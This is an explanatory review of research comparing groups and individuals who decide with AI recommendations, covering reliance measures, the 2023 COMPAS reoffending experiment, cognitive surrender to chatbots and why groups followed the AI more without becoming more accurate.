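# Groups and Individuals Deciding with AI Advice: Accuracy, Confidence and Rejecting Wrong Recommendations

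## What is being compared when people decide with AI, alone or in a group?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer and people make the final decision. For example, a doctor may see a suggested diagnosis next to a scan, or a judge may see a risk score next to a defendant's record. Experiments often study one person deciding alone with AI, but many consequential decisions are made by groups that must settle on a single answer. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on an algorithm for child protection, lists juries, parole boards, health care expert boards and hiring committees as examples of such groups.

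For example, a file might give a defendant's age, charge and earlier convictions, and the question is whether police will arrest this person again within two years. The AI recommendation is the answer an AI system proposes, in this case "yes", which the people deciding may accept or reject. One person reads the file and the recommendation alone and writes down a final answer. Three other people read the same file and recommendation, discuss them and give one joint answer. A 2023 randomised experiment on predicting reoffending put individuals and groups in a similar position. The comparison includes more than who was right more often, because people can reach a right answer by following good advice or by rejecting bad advice.

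### The four outcomes

The AI recommendation is either right or wrong, and the final answer either matches it or differs from it. In a hypothetical example, a person working alone and a group each judge 100 files, and the AI is right on 60 of them.

| | Final answer matches the AI recommendation | Final answer differs from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (60 files) | Right answer: lone person 48, group 54 | Wrong answer: lone person 12, group 6 |
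| AI wrong (40 files) | Wrong answer: lone person 20, group 26 | Right answer: lone person 20, group 14 |

Reliance is the share of all cases in which the final answer matches the AI recommendation, here 68% for the lone person and 80% for the group. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people end up following, 50% for the lone person and 65% for the group. Under-reliance is the share of correct recommendations that they end up rejecting, 20% for the lone person and 10% for the group. Overturning means giving a final answer that differs from the AI recommendation, whether or not the person first held another view. Discrimination is how much more often people follow the AI when it is right than when it is wrong, which is 30 percentage points for the lone person (80% minus 50%) and 25 for the group (90% minus 65%).

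When only two answers are possible, final accuracy follows from these figures. Write *p* for the share of cases in which the AI is right, *U* for under-reliance and *O* for over-reliance:

accuracy = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*)

For the lone person this gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, and for the group 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.68. Their accuracy is the same, although the group accepted more of the AI's correct recommendations and rejected fewer of its wrong ones. Someone who followed every recommendation would score 60%, with a discrimination of zero. The formula also implies that the more often the AI is right, the more under-reliance lowers accuracy and the less over-reliance does.

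When there are more than two possible answers, people who reject a wrong recommendation may still choose another wrong answer, in which case the formula overstates how well they decided. The table also has no cell for people who decline to answer. This may matter, because *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to withhold an answer, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded.

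All of these terms describe behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance from trust, which is a state of mind. People may follow a system because they trust it, but also to save time or reduce their workload. One proposed cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the habit of following an automated aid instead of checking other available information. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that over-reliance is harder to detect in life choices or ethical judgements, which have no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

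Even where a benchmark exists, a match between the final answer and the AI's is weak evidence of influence, because the person may have chosen that answer before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them addressed this by collecting a first answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then look only at cases where the first answer differed from the AI's, and measure how often people who began wrong switched to its right answer and how often people who began right rejected its wrong one. This is harder with groups, because three members may start out split two to one, leaving no single first view from which to measure a change.

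Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A person who reports 80% confidence on fifty files and gets forty of them right is well calibrated on those files. If the same person got only twenty-five right, they would be overconfident.

### What counts as a group

A discussing group talks and then gives one joint answer. Suppose two members of the trio think the defendant will be arrested again and one does not. If the group must reach consensus, it cannot answer "yes" until the dissenter gives in. If it decides by majority after talking, the dissenter can try to change another member's mind, but the other two can still answer "yes" if neither is persuaded. Researchers can also collect separate votes, where people answer independently without discussion and a rule such as majority combines their answers. Under majority rule, the trio's answer is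 then "yes", and the other two never hear what the dissenter noticed in the file.

A group of three has three times the labour of one person and a better chance of including someone who is good at the task. Psychologists who study groups therefore often compare them with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working alone, whose results the researchers combine afterwards. A group that discusses the task may do better than the average member of its nominal group but worse than the best member. Most disagreements over whether "groups are better" look smaller once it is clear whether a study compared groups with the average member or the best one.

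### Groups without AI

In some tasks, one member can prove an answer to the others. Once somebody solves an algebra problem, for example, the rest can check the solution and adopt it. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin's phrase for this is "truth wins". In a judgement task, nobody can supply such a proof. A forecast of rearrest has a correct answer, but it isn't known until long after the decision. For the group it therefore works as a judgement task, and a member who happens to be right can only offer arguments. It also differs from a hidden-profile task, in which members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds privately, because in the opening case everyone has read the same file.

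*The Task Space* (2026) is the widest test of this distinction. In it, 1,231 people worked alone, in threes or in sixes on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. Groups outperformed a randomly chosen member of a nominal group on 19 of the 20 tasks, but outperformed the best member on only five. In the researchers' statistical model, the strongest predictor of a group advantage was how demonstrably correct a task's answer could be, while uncertainty about whether a solution was correct predicted a smaller one. The group advantage was among the largest for unscrambling words and among the smallest for a moral dilemma. These are correlations across tasks, since the researchers did not vary demonstrability by itself, but they fit Laughlin's account well.

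The role of task complexity is less settled. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) varied complexity while holding the rest of the task fixed. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms to maximise the students' total satisfaction, under constraints such as keeping two particular students apart. A simple version had six students, four rooms and two constraints, and a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. The researchers tested everyone's skill in a first round, then compared 196 groups of three, whose members could talk by text chat, with 234 individuals.

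Across the levels of complexity, the groups' solutions scored higher than those of a random individual and slightly lower than those of the best scorer in a nominal group. Relative efficiency, measured as the score divided by the time taken, changed with complexity. Groups were less efficient than well-chosen individuals on simple tasks but more efficient than even the most efficient individual on the most complex ones. About 14% of the time, the groups failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with about 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. So a group can find the better answer and not choose it, which could also happen when one member has spotted an AI's mistake.

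*Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task and found the opposite, with collaboration helping on simple versions and hurting on complex ones. The participants were students working online, and group members could see and hear each other. The study was small. The researchers planned for 152 participants but analysed 85, which left 21 people, or seven groups of three, in each group condition. Its complex version, with eight students to assign to six rooms, was also far easier than the hardest ones of 2021. *The Task Space* is the better guide here. It found that small groups did better relative to the average individual as room assignment became more complex, but worse as a game of Whac-a-Mole became more complex. Complexity alone therefore does not predict whether three people will do better than one.

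### The lone user with a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides a useful baseline for individuals deciding with AI. In its experiments, Shaw and Nave studied what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each invite a quick but wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

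In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI, while 238 could open a chatbot beside each puzzle. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the model's ability hardly mattered because hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one. Each answer came with a short, confident explanation. Participants with access opened the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of about 13 percentage points.

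The second of those figures is hard to interpret because it covers only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot. The wrong answer was also the one intuition suggests, so some participants would have given it anyway. Accuracy is the safer measure because the study randomized who had access and which answers were wrong. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Wrong chatbot answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, beyond the errors people would have made without AI.

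Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, participants with access to it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without access. Participants who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

Shaw and Nave then tried to change the behaviour. A 30-second limit in the second experiment lowered accuracy generally, but left the gap between puzzles with right and wrong AI answers largely in place. In the third, with 450 people, half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. The rest had neither money nor feedback. Among people who opened the chatbot, the payments and feedback together had a large effect:

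| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overturned the chatbot when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |

With payment and feedback, discrimination rose from about 8 points to about 35, which is strong evidence that people using AI alone can do better than they do by default. The design does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which may explain much of the gain because it revealed how often the chatbot failed. Wrong answers from the chatbot still did harm. Paid participants solved 64.2% of the puzzles on a trial without AI but 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a wider gap than among unpaid participants (42.4% and 30.7%). The gap was wider because the incentives and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, so they had more correct answers to lose when the chatbot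 was wrong.

In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence after every puzzle, which allows a rough check of calibration. Their confidence averaged 82.2% when AI was available. They solved 74.4% of puzzles when the chatbot's answer was right and 37.7% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not differ reliably between the two. Higher confidence was still associated with accuracy, with 22% higher odds of being right for every ten additional points.

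Across the three experiments, when people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and got the right one in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the wrong one in 7.1%. Shaw does not regard following AI as irrational in itself. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), he says that AI can improve judgement in many settings and calls the puzzles "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map".

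Participants with greater trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were more likely to overturn them. Everyone in the experiments worked alone, but a group of three could easily include both kinds of people. Since the right answers to these puzzles can be demonstrated, a member who saw the trick might well have talked the others out of the chatbot's mistake. Shaw and Nave list the presence of other people among the influences that remain to be tested.

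## What did the main direct comparison of groups and individuals find?

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 326 online workers predicted whether defendants would reoffend, either alone or in groups of two or three. Everyone saw an AI recommendation for each case. Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they were not reliably more accurate. When groups rejected a wrong recommendation, their members were more confident in the answer than individuals who did the same.

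The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they filed their plan before collecting data. This makes it harder to choose the most flattering analysis afterwards, but some of the results below come from analyses the researchers describe as exploratory.

### The algorithm and the cases

The recommendations came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that many US states have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS is much older than the chatbots in more recent experiments. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), a news release about research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, dates the tool to 1998 and reports that it uses 137 variables for each person.

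COMPAS scores risk from 1 to 10, but participants never saw the score. Chiang and colleagues followed Dressel and Farid in converting scores of 5 or more into the prediction "will reoffend" and lower scores into "will not reoffend". COMPAS itself labels scores of 5 to 7 "medium" and only scores of 8 to 10 "high", according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article about another risk assessment tool. Participants therefore saw the same recommendation for medium-risk and high-risk defendants, and the algorithm didn't show them which scores were near the cutoff.

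Each case was a short profile of a real defendant from Broward County, Florida, between 2013 and 2014. It listed eight features, including age, gender, race, earlier adult and juvenile offences, and the current charge. The data also record whether the defendant reoffended in the following two years, so each case has a correct answer. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) makes clear that "reoffending" in this dataset means a new arrest, so a person who committed a crime without being caught counts as not having reoffended.

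### What the participants did

Group members had to be online at the same time to talk, so the researchers recruited in two stages. In the first, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged nine profiles without AI. One of the nine was an attention check that told them which answer to select. Of the 1,444 workers who passed it, 326 took part in the second stage a few days later.

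In the second stage, participants first worked alone on nine practice tasks, made up of eight real cases and another attention check. For each case, they saw the COMPAS prediction, made their own, and then learned whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS was right on five of the eight real cases, or 62.5%, while participants averaged 63.1%. A summary page then showed how they and the algorithm had done on each case. Participants therefore had good reason, before the main part began, to think that the algorithm made many mistakes and was about as accurate as they were.

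Participants then completed six formal cases, this time without feedback. Those working alone read the profile and the recommendation and gave an answer. Those in groups saw the same information next to a chatroom, where each person had an animal avatar. The first chat message came from an automated "risk analysis bot" and repeated the recommendation. Each group had to reach consensus before submitting an answer.

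After each case, participants rated their confidence in the final answer from 1 (not confident at all) to 5 (extremely confident). Group members separately rated their confidence in their shared answer. Participants earned $1 for the session plus 40 cents for each correct answer on the formal cases, for a maximum bonus of $2.40.

The six cases came from a pool of 30 and always included three Black and three White defendants. Two of the six were "twins", whose profiles and outcomes were identical except for race. The researchers chose this arrangement to compare how people treated defendants of different races, but it also affected how hard the task was.

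### Accuracy and reliance

The table gives the main results. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if individuals and groups did not differ. Researchers usually call a difference significant when this value is below 0.05. The adjusted values are higher than the raw ones because they account for several related tests.

| | 93 individuals | 92 groups | *p*-value |
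|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% | 0.452 |
| Reliance | 60% | 73% | below 0.001 |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% | 0.009 (adjusted) |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% | 0.010 (adjusted) |
| Confidence after overturning a wrong recommendation (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 4.09 | 0.047 (adjusted) |

Over six cases, the average group gave the same answer as COMPAS 4.4 times and the average individual 3.6 times. Groups rejected fewer of COMPAS's correct recommendations than individuals did, but they also overturned fewer of its wrong ones (32%, compared with 47% for individuals).

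Neither individuals nor groups were good at telling the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones. Individuals followed the AI in 63% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a difference of 10 percentage points. Groups followed it in 76% and 68% of these cases, respectively, a difference of 8 points. Discussing the cases therefore did not visibly help people make this distinction.

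The lack of a significant difference in accuracy does not show that groups and individuals are equally accurate. The range calculated from the reported test runs from groups being about four percentage points less accurate than individuals to about nine points more accurate. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for groups, but it could have missed a modest one. Always following COMPAS would have given an average accuracy of 56.7%, which is between the scores for the two conditions.

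The experiment also compared groups with the average person, an easier standard to beat than a group's best member, and the groups used about two and a half times as many people per answer. In *The Task Space*, groups without AI usually did better than the average person, but in this experiment discussion produced no clear gain.

*Toward an Integrative Study of Human-AI Interaction* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a later, large experiment with a similar result on accuracy. It tested how conversation and information about other people's behaviour affect individuals' reliance on an algorithm. Both changed how much performance feedback and explanations of the model affected reliance, but neither made predictions more accurate. The experiment measured what individuals did after social contact, so it did not repeat the comparison between answers given jointly and answers given alone.

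Participants saw the recommendation from the start and never recorded a first answer, so the experiment cannot show who changed their mind and who would have agreed with it anyway. In a pilot study, other people judged the same 30 cases alone and without AI, and their answers matched the COMPAS prediction only 42.3% of the time. Agreement rates of 60% and 73% are well above that and are hard to explain without some influence from the algorithm.

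The pilot is less helpful for explaining the gap between groups and individuals, because neither it nor the main experiment included groups that decided without AI. Discussion alone might have moved people towards the answers that COMPAS happened to give, for example by drawing their attention to a long criminal record. Testing both individuals and groups with and without the recommendation could have separated the effect of discussing a case from the effect of discussing a recommendation.

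### Confidence

Across all cases, groups were slightly more confident than individuals in both their correct and incorrect answers, but neither difference was significant. The researchers then divided the correct and incorrect answers further by whether they matched the AI recommendation. Individuals were much less confident when they departed from the AI than when they followed it, but groups showed no similar drop.

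Groups and individuals differed significantly in only one of the four possible outcomes, when they rejected a wrong recommendation and so gave the correct answer. The difference was 0.28 points on the five-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups may be better calibrated when they choose not to rely on the AI.

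The statistical evidence for this result is weaker than for the results on reliance. The adjusted *p*-value of 0.047 is only just below the usual threshold. It is also unclear whether the test treated group members' ratings as independent, even though members rated the same joint answer after the same conversation. If it did, it overstated the evidence, and a small correction would raise the *p*-value above 0.05. The two averages also describe different sets of decisions, because groups overturned wrong recommendations less often than individuals did.

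### Understanding, race and credit

The researchers also tested whether people had learned how the algorithm worked. After fifteen tasks with the algorithm, including the attention check, participants rated how strongly each of the eight features influenced its predictions. The researchers correlated these ratings with the actual strength of the relationship between each feature and the COMPAS prediction. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none, the average was 0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for people in groups, which is not a significant difference. Both averages were close to 0, so neither set of participants had much idea of what drove the algorithm's predictions.

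Groups' accuracy differed less by defendants' race than individuals' accuracy did. Individuals were right on 48.4% of Black defendants and did 14 percentage points better on White defendants, whereas groups were right on 56.9% and 58.7%, a gap of 1.8 points. This is surprising because groups followed COMPAS more, and its errors were racially imbalanced. In the pool of 30 cases, it wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but for only 11.1% of the White ones. Chiang and colleagues conclude that groups' decisions were fairer by the standard of accuracy equality, under which predictions should be equally accurate for both races.

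That conclusion rests on one of three main measures of fairness. The second was how much more often people predicted reoffending for Black defendants than for White ones, and it was almost the same for individuals and groups, at about 9 and 8 percentage points. The third compared the answers to each pair of twin cases and also showed no difference. The *p*-value for the accuracy gap was 0.028, uncorrected for testing three main measures. Multiplying it by three, the simplest correction, gives 0.084, which is no longer significant. *Better Together?* cites the experiment as evidence that groups tend to make fairer decisions than individuals with AI support, but this result is too weak to support that claim.

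Finally, the researchers revealed the correct answer to each formal case and asked participants to divide the credit or blame by adjusting a pie chart. Individuals divided it between themselves and the AI, while group members could also assign a share to their teammates. To make the two comparable, the researchers divided each share by an equal split, which is a half for individuals and a third for group members, so a value of 1 means an equal share.

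When the final answer was correct, individuals assigned the AI 0.89 of an equal share of responsibility, and group members assigned it 0.96. Group members also assigned themselves less responsibility than individuals did (1.01 times an equal share, compared with 1.10). These differences came mainly from cases in which the AI had been right. When the final answer was wrong, individuals and group members did not differ significantly in how they assigned responsibility, so the experiment provides no evidence that groups blame the AI more readily.

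The finding of "more credit to the AI" depends on this scaling. Without it, individuals gave the AI about 45% of the total credit and group members, who had another party to credit, gave it about 32%. The tests also treated every rating as independent, although each person gave several ratings and members of a group rated the same decisions, so the very small *p*-values for credit are probably too small.

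### Groups whose members thought differently

Groups varied in how much they relied on the AI. In an exploratory analysis, Chiang and colleagues examined whether cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how members approached the task, affected this. They measured diversity with the eight real profiles from the recruitment stage, which differed in race, seriousness of the charge and outcome but were otherwise nearly the same.

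For each person, the researchers calculated two numbers. The first, *r*, was how much more often the person predicted reoffending for Black defendants than for White ones. The second, *c*, was how much more often the person predicted it for defendants charged with a felony than for those charged with a misdemeanour, a less serious offence. Together the two numbers form an arrow on a plane, **s** = (*r*, *c*), and the similarity of two members *i* and *j* is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

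similarity(*i*, *j*) = (**s***ᵢ* · **s***ⱼ*) / (|**s***ᵢ*| |**s***ⱼ*|)

The score is 1 when two people lean in the same direction and −1 when they lean in opposite directions. A group counted as highly diverse only if every pair of its members had a negative score. Thirteen groups met this condition and 79 did not.

The diverse groups followed the AI on 60% of cases, significantly less often than the other groups, which followed it on 75% (*p* = 0.033). People working alone also followed it on 60%, which suggests that agreement among members may help explain why groups relied on the AI more. But the diverse groups were not reliably more accurate. They also treated twin defendants less equally, and tended to predict reoffending for the White twin but not for the Black one. There were only 13 groups, and this tendency reflects a net difference of three.

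Some of the apparent effect of diversity could also be an effect of group size, because pairs can qualify as diverse more easily than trios. A pair needs only one negative similarity score, whereas all three of a trio's scores must be negative. Chiang and colleagues warn against over-interpreting this analysis and present it as a lead for later studies.

### Who ended up alone and who ended up in a group

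Assignment to the group and individual conditions was not fully random. Participants assigned to the group condition waited in an online lobby for two others, and if the group was not full after five minutes, the software moved them to the individual condition. This happened to 22 of the 93 individuals in the results, so a difference between the conditions could partly reflect differences between the people in them.

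Some of the three-person groups also lost a member. The software removed anyone who was inactive for more than two minutes, and other people left on their own. Of the 92 groups in the results, 49 still had three people at the end and 43 had become pairs. Those who remained were presumably more engaged than those who left, which should, if anything, have helped the groups' accuracy.

Chiang and colleagues compared the two conditions on the practice tasks, which everyone had completed alone, and found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance. This is reassuring because these are the two behaviours that matter most, although a check based on so few cases could easily miss a small difference. The 22 reassigned people are unlikely to account for all of the 13-point gap in reliance, but they could much more easily account for the confidence result.

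The groups in this experiment were pairs and trios, which differ when members disagree. A pair is evenly split, while a trio always has a majority on one side, even if the rules require all three to agree. The main results combine the two sizes, so they do not show whether one relied on the AI more than the other.

### How typical the task was

The cases were unusually hard. In the pilot, people working without AI were right on 47.5% of them, slightly worse than a coin toss, and COMPAS was right on 56.7%. People and COMPAS both do better on the wider set of Broward County defendants from which the cases came. Lin and colleagues found that laypeople predicted new arrests in that set with 62% accuracy without feedback and 64% with it, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dartmouth reports similar figures from Dressel and Farid's research, in which online workers' pooled answers reached 67%.

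Because the task was so hard, people had little knowledge of their own with which to correct the algorithm. On 80% of the cases, at least a fifth of pilot participants disagreed with the majority. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this difficulty and disagreement may encourage people to rely on the AI, perhaps more so in groups. The practice tasks may also have encouraged reliance, because COMPAS did somewhat better on them than on the formal cases. Participants received no feedback on the formal cases that could have revealed the change.

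The algorithm was also only slightly more accurate than the people using it, which will not be true of every algorithm. When Lin and colleagues asked people to predict new arrests for violent crimes only, COMPAS was 89% accurate and people without feedback were 60% accurate. Only 11% of defendants had such an arrest, so predicting that nobody would be arrested would also have been 89% accurate. If individuals and groups had accepted and rejected recommendations from such an algorithm at the same rates as in the 2023 experiment, individuals would have been right about 61% of the time and groups about 71%. These figures are hypothetical, since people may well behave differently with a better algorithm, but the tie in accuracy may not carry over to other systems.

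The participants were anonymous laypeople who discussed six cases by typing to each other and had no further contact. Chiang and colleagues caution against applying the results to groups whose members know each other, work together over a long period or have expertise in the subject. All three are usually true of a parole board or a panel of doctors. A jury is closer to the groups in the experiment, since its members are mostly strangers without legal training, but jurors talk face to face and can spend days on a single case.

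## Why did groups follow the AI more without becoming more accurate?

Groups in the 2023 experiment followed COMPAS on 73% of cases and individuals on 60%, but groups were not reliably more accurate. This is mostly because COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases, so following it more often gave groups nearly as many additional wrong answers as right ones. It is harder to explain why groups followed it more. Chiang and colleagues proposed several reasons but did not test them.

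### When following the AI more improves accuracy

Recall that, with two possible answers, accuracy is *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*), where *p* is how often the AI is right, *U* is under-reliance and *O* is over-reliance. With the rates from the experiment, this becomes:

individuals: 0.63*p* + 0.47(1 − *p*) = 0.47 + 0.16*p*

groups: 0.76*p* + 0.32(1 − *p*) = 0.32 + 0.44*p*

groups' advantage: 0.28*p* − 0.15

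For every 100 correct recommendations, groups gave 13 more right answers than individuals, and for every 100 wrong recommendations they gave 15 fewer. These gains and losses cancel out when the share of correct recommendations, *p*, is 0.15/0.28, or about 0.54. COMPAS's accuracy was only just above that.

| AI's accuracy | Individuals' accuracy | Groups' accuracy | Groups' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
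| 50% | 55.0% | 54.0% | −1.0 points |
| 56.7% (COMPAS) | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.9 points |
| 70% | 58.2% | 62.8% | 4.6 points |
| 90% | 61.4% | 71.6% | 10.2 points |

The second row differs slightly from the accuracy that Chiang and colleagues measured (55.3% and 57.8%) because the rates are rounded averages and participants did not all see the same number of correct recommendations. The true break-even point could be well above or below 0.54, because the differences of 13 and 15 points each have a standard error of about five points.

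The last two rows assume that people would treat a better AI as they treated COMPAS, which is unlikely. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that people quickly come to over-rely on automation that performs well and under-rely on automation that performs badly. Participants in the 2023 experiment had just seen COMPAS get three of eight practice cases wrong. If it had got them all right, individuals might have followed nearly every recommendation, and groups could not have followed many more. Even at the rates in the table, groups would do better than individuals with a 90% accurate AI because they would reject fewer of its correct recommendations, and they would still be far less accurate than the AI alone.

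### Accepting more advice without sorting it better

Groups could have gained more from the same algorithm if discussion had helped them spot its mistakes. But their discrimination was 8 percentage points, compared with 10 for individuals. The same formula, rewritten in terms of reliance (*R*) and discrimination (*D*), shows how much each of these matters:

accuracy = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*R* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*D*

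For an AI as accurate as COMPAS, the multiplier is 0.13 on reliance and 0.49 on discrimination. Ten more points of reliance therefore add only 1.3 points of accuracy, while ten more points of discrimination add almost five. The groups' additional reliance raised their accuracy by just under two points, and their slightly lower discrimination lowered it by about one. With a 90% accurate AI, by contrast, ten more points of reliance add eight points of accuracy, while ten more points of discrimination add less than two.

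Schoeffer and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the quantity and the quality of reliance. They prove that when people cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, their expected accuracy still rises linearly with reliance, provided the AI is better than chance, but never exceeds the AI's accuracy. This is the formula above with *D* set to zero. At the observed levels of reliance, individuals who could not tell the difference would have been right on about 51% of cases, and groups on about 53%. Any ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones therefore added only four or five percentage points.

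High reliance also limits how much people can gain from telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Anyone who follows 73% of the recommendations, as the groups did, from an AI that is right on 57% of cases must follow some wrong ones and cannot score above 84%. At the individuals' 60% reliance, the limit is 97%. Neither limit mattered much in practice, because both groups and individuals scored far below them.

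The difference in discrimination between groups and individuals is too small to interpret by itself. Chiang and colleagues tested over-reliance and under-reliance separately but did not test discrimination. A rough calculation from the variation they report gives a standard error of about seven points for the difference between 8 and 10. Groups could therefore have been somewhat better or worse than individuals at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, but there is no sign in the data that they were better.

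It is also unclear how much better anyone could have done on these cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes as a benchmark the accuracy that would result from optimally combining people's own predictions with the AI's. Calculating it requires a prediction from each person before they see the recommendation, which the 2023 experiment did not collect.

The pilot study offers a rough substitute. Without AI, people were right on 47.5% of the cases and gave the same answer as COMPAS on 42.3%. Let *x* be how often they matched COMPAS when it was right, and *y* how often they matched it when it was wrong. If all 30 cases counted equally, then:

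0.567*x* + 0.433*y* = 0.423

0.567*x* + 0.433(1 − *y*) = 0.475

Solving these gives about 41% for *x* and 44% for *y*. People's own answers therefore agreed with COMPAS slightly less often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they were not a useful guide to when to reject it. Discussion may have failed to help in large part because members had little relevant knowledge to pool.

Individuals who saw the recommendation agreed with COMPAS more often than pilot participants did, by about 22 percentage points when it was right and 9 when it was wrong. This comparison is only approximate because the pilot involved different people. Working in a group raised acceptance further, but by almost the same amount whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

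People deciding alone are also often poor at discriminating between correct and wrong AI advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% when it was wrong, a discrimination of 16 points. Seeing the candidates made people significantly more accurate on questions the model had answered correctly, but not on those it had got wrong.

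### How the recommendation entered the discussion

Chiang and colleagues read the chat logs of all the groups and found that discussion often started from the AI's answer. One group's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction." In another, a member opened by saying that the defendant had one earlier offence and that the case could go either way, then reported the machine's prediction. In conversations like these, members often went on to argue for or against the AI's answer using details in the defendant's profile.

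Other members formed a view from the profile and then cited the AI in support. One thought a defendant would not reoffend because she had stayed out of trouble for 42 years, and added that the machine agreed. Used this way, the recommendation works like another vote. If the two members of a pair disagree, it can make the split look like two against one.

Counting the AI as another vote is a problem because everyone had seen its answer before the discussion started. A member who agreed with COMPAS may have done so because of COMPAS, in which case their agreement added no new evidence. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that this kind of agreement can still persuade people. Its participants worked alone and saw separate AI outputs for two types of input, both from the same model. The combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two outputs matched, but participants were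 more likely to follow it when the outputs agreed. The researchers do not claim to have shown that people were following a perceived majority, and other explanations are possible.

In the logs, groups also used the AI to settle disagreements. In one group of three, a member thought that a 33-year-old charged with stealing a car might reoffend, but was unsure. Another thought he would not. The third wavered, then suggested, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member agreed to go along with the others. Nobody in this exchange gave a reason to think the machine was right about this defendant.

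Some members repeated the AI's recommendation during the discussion, which kept it from being forgotten. Others discussed whether to trust it. One argued for the opposite answer, partly because "The machine was wrong on many cases in the learning part" (the practice tasks). Some groups never mentioned the AI, although it may still have influenced what their members thought of the case.

These examples show that each of these things happened, but Chiang and colleagues do not report how often groups used the AI in each way, or whether groups that used it to settle disagreements followed it more than other groups. People working alone left no comparable record of their reasoning, so they may have used the recommendation as a starting point or to settle their own doubts just as often.

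### The proposed explanations

Based on the logs, Chiang and colleagues suggest several reasons why groups might rely on AI more. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Individuals and groups both saw the recommendation from the start, so anchoring alone does not explain a difference between them. The researchers point out that discussion could strengthen anchoring if every member begins near the same answer, or weaken it if someone disagrees.

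Another possibility is that reminders gave the recommendation more weight. The researchers suggest that members who kept repeating it may have seemed to be defending the AI's authority, and that others felt pressure to give way so the group could finish. The chatroom's automated opening message may have contributed by showing groups the recommendation a second time. Running the experiment without that message could test how much of the gap in reliance the message explains.

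The remaining two explanations, tiebreaking and the bandwagon effect, work together. A group that must reach consensus needs a way to settle disagreements, and the AI's answer is already on the screen. Once one member proposes following it, others may agree because people tend to do what those around them do, especially when a decision is demanding. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups are most likely to accept the AI's answer when members hold weak and conflicting opinions. When one member strongly objects, the group may reject the AI's answer. In one group, a member reported the AI's prediction that a defendant would reoffend, another objected that his only earlier offence was committed as a juvenile, and the other two quickly agreed with the objection.

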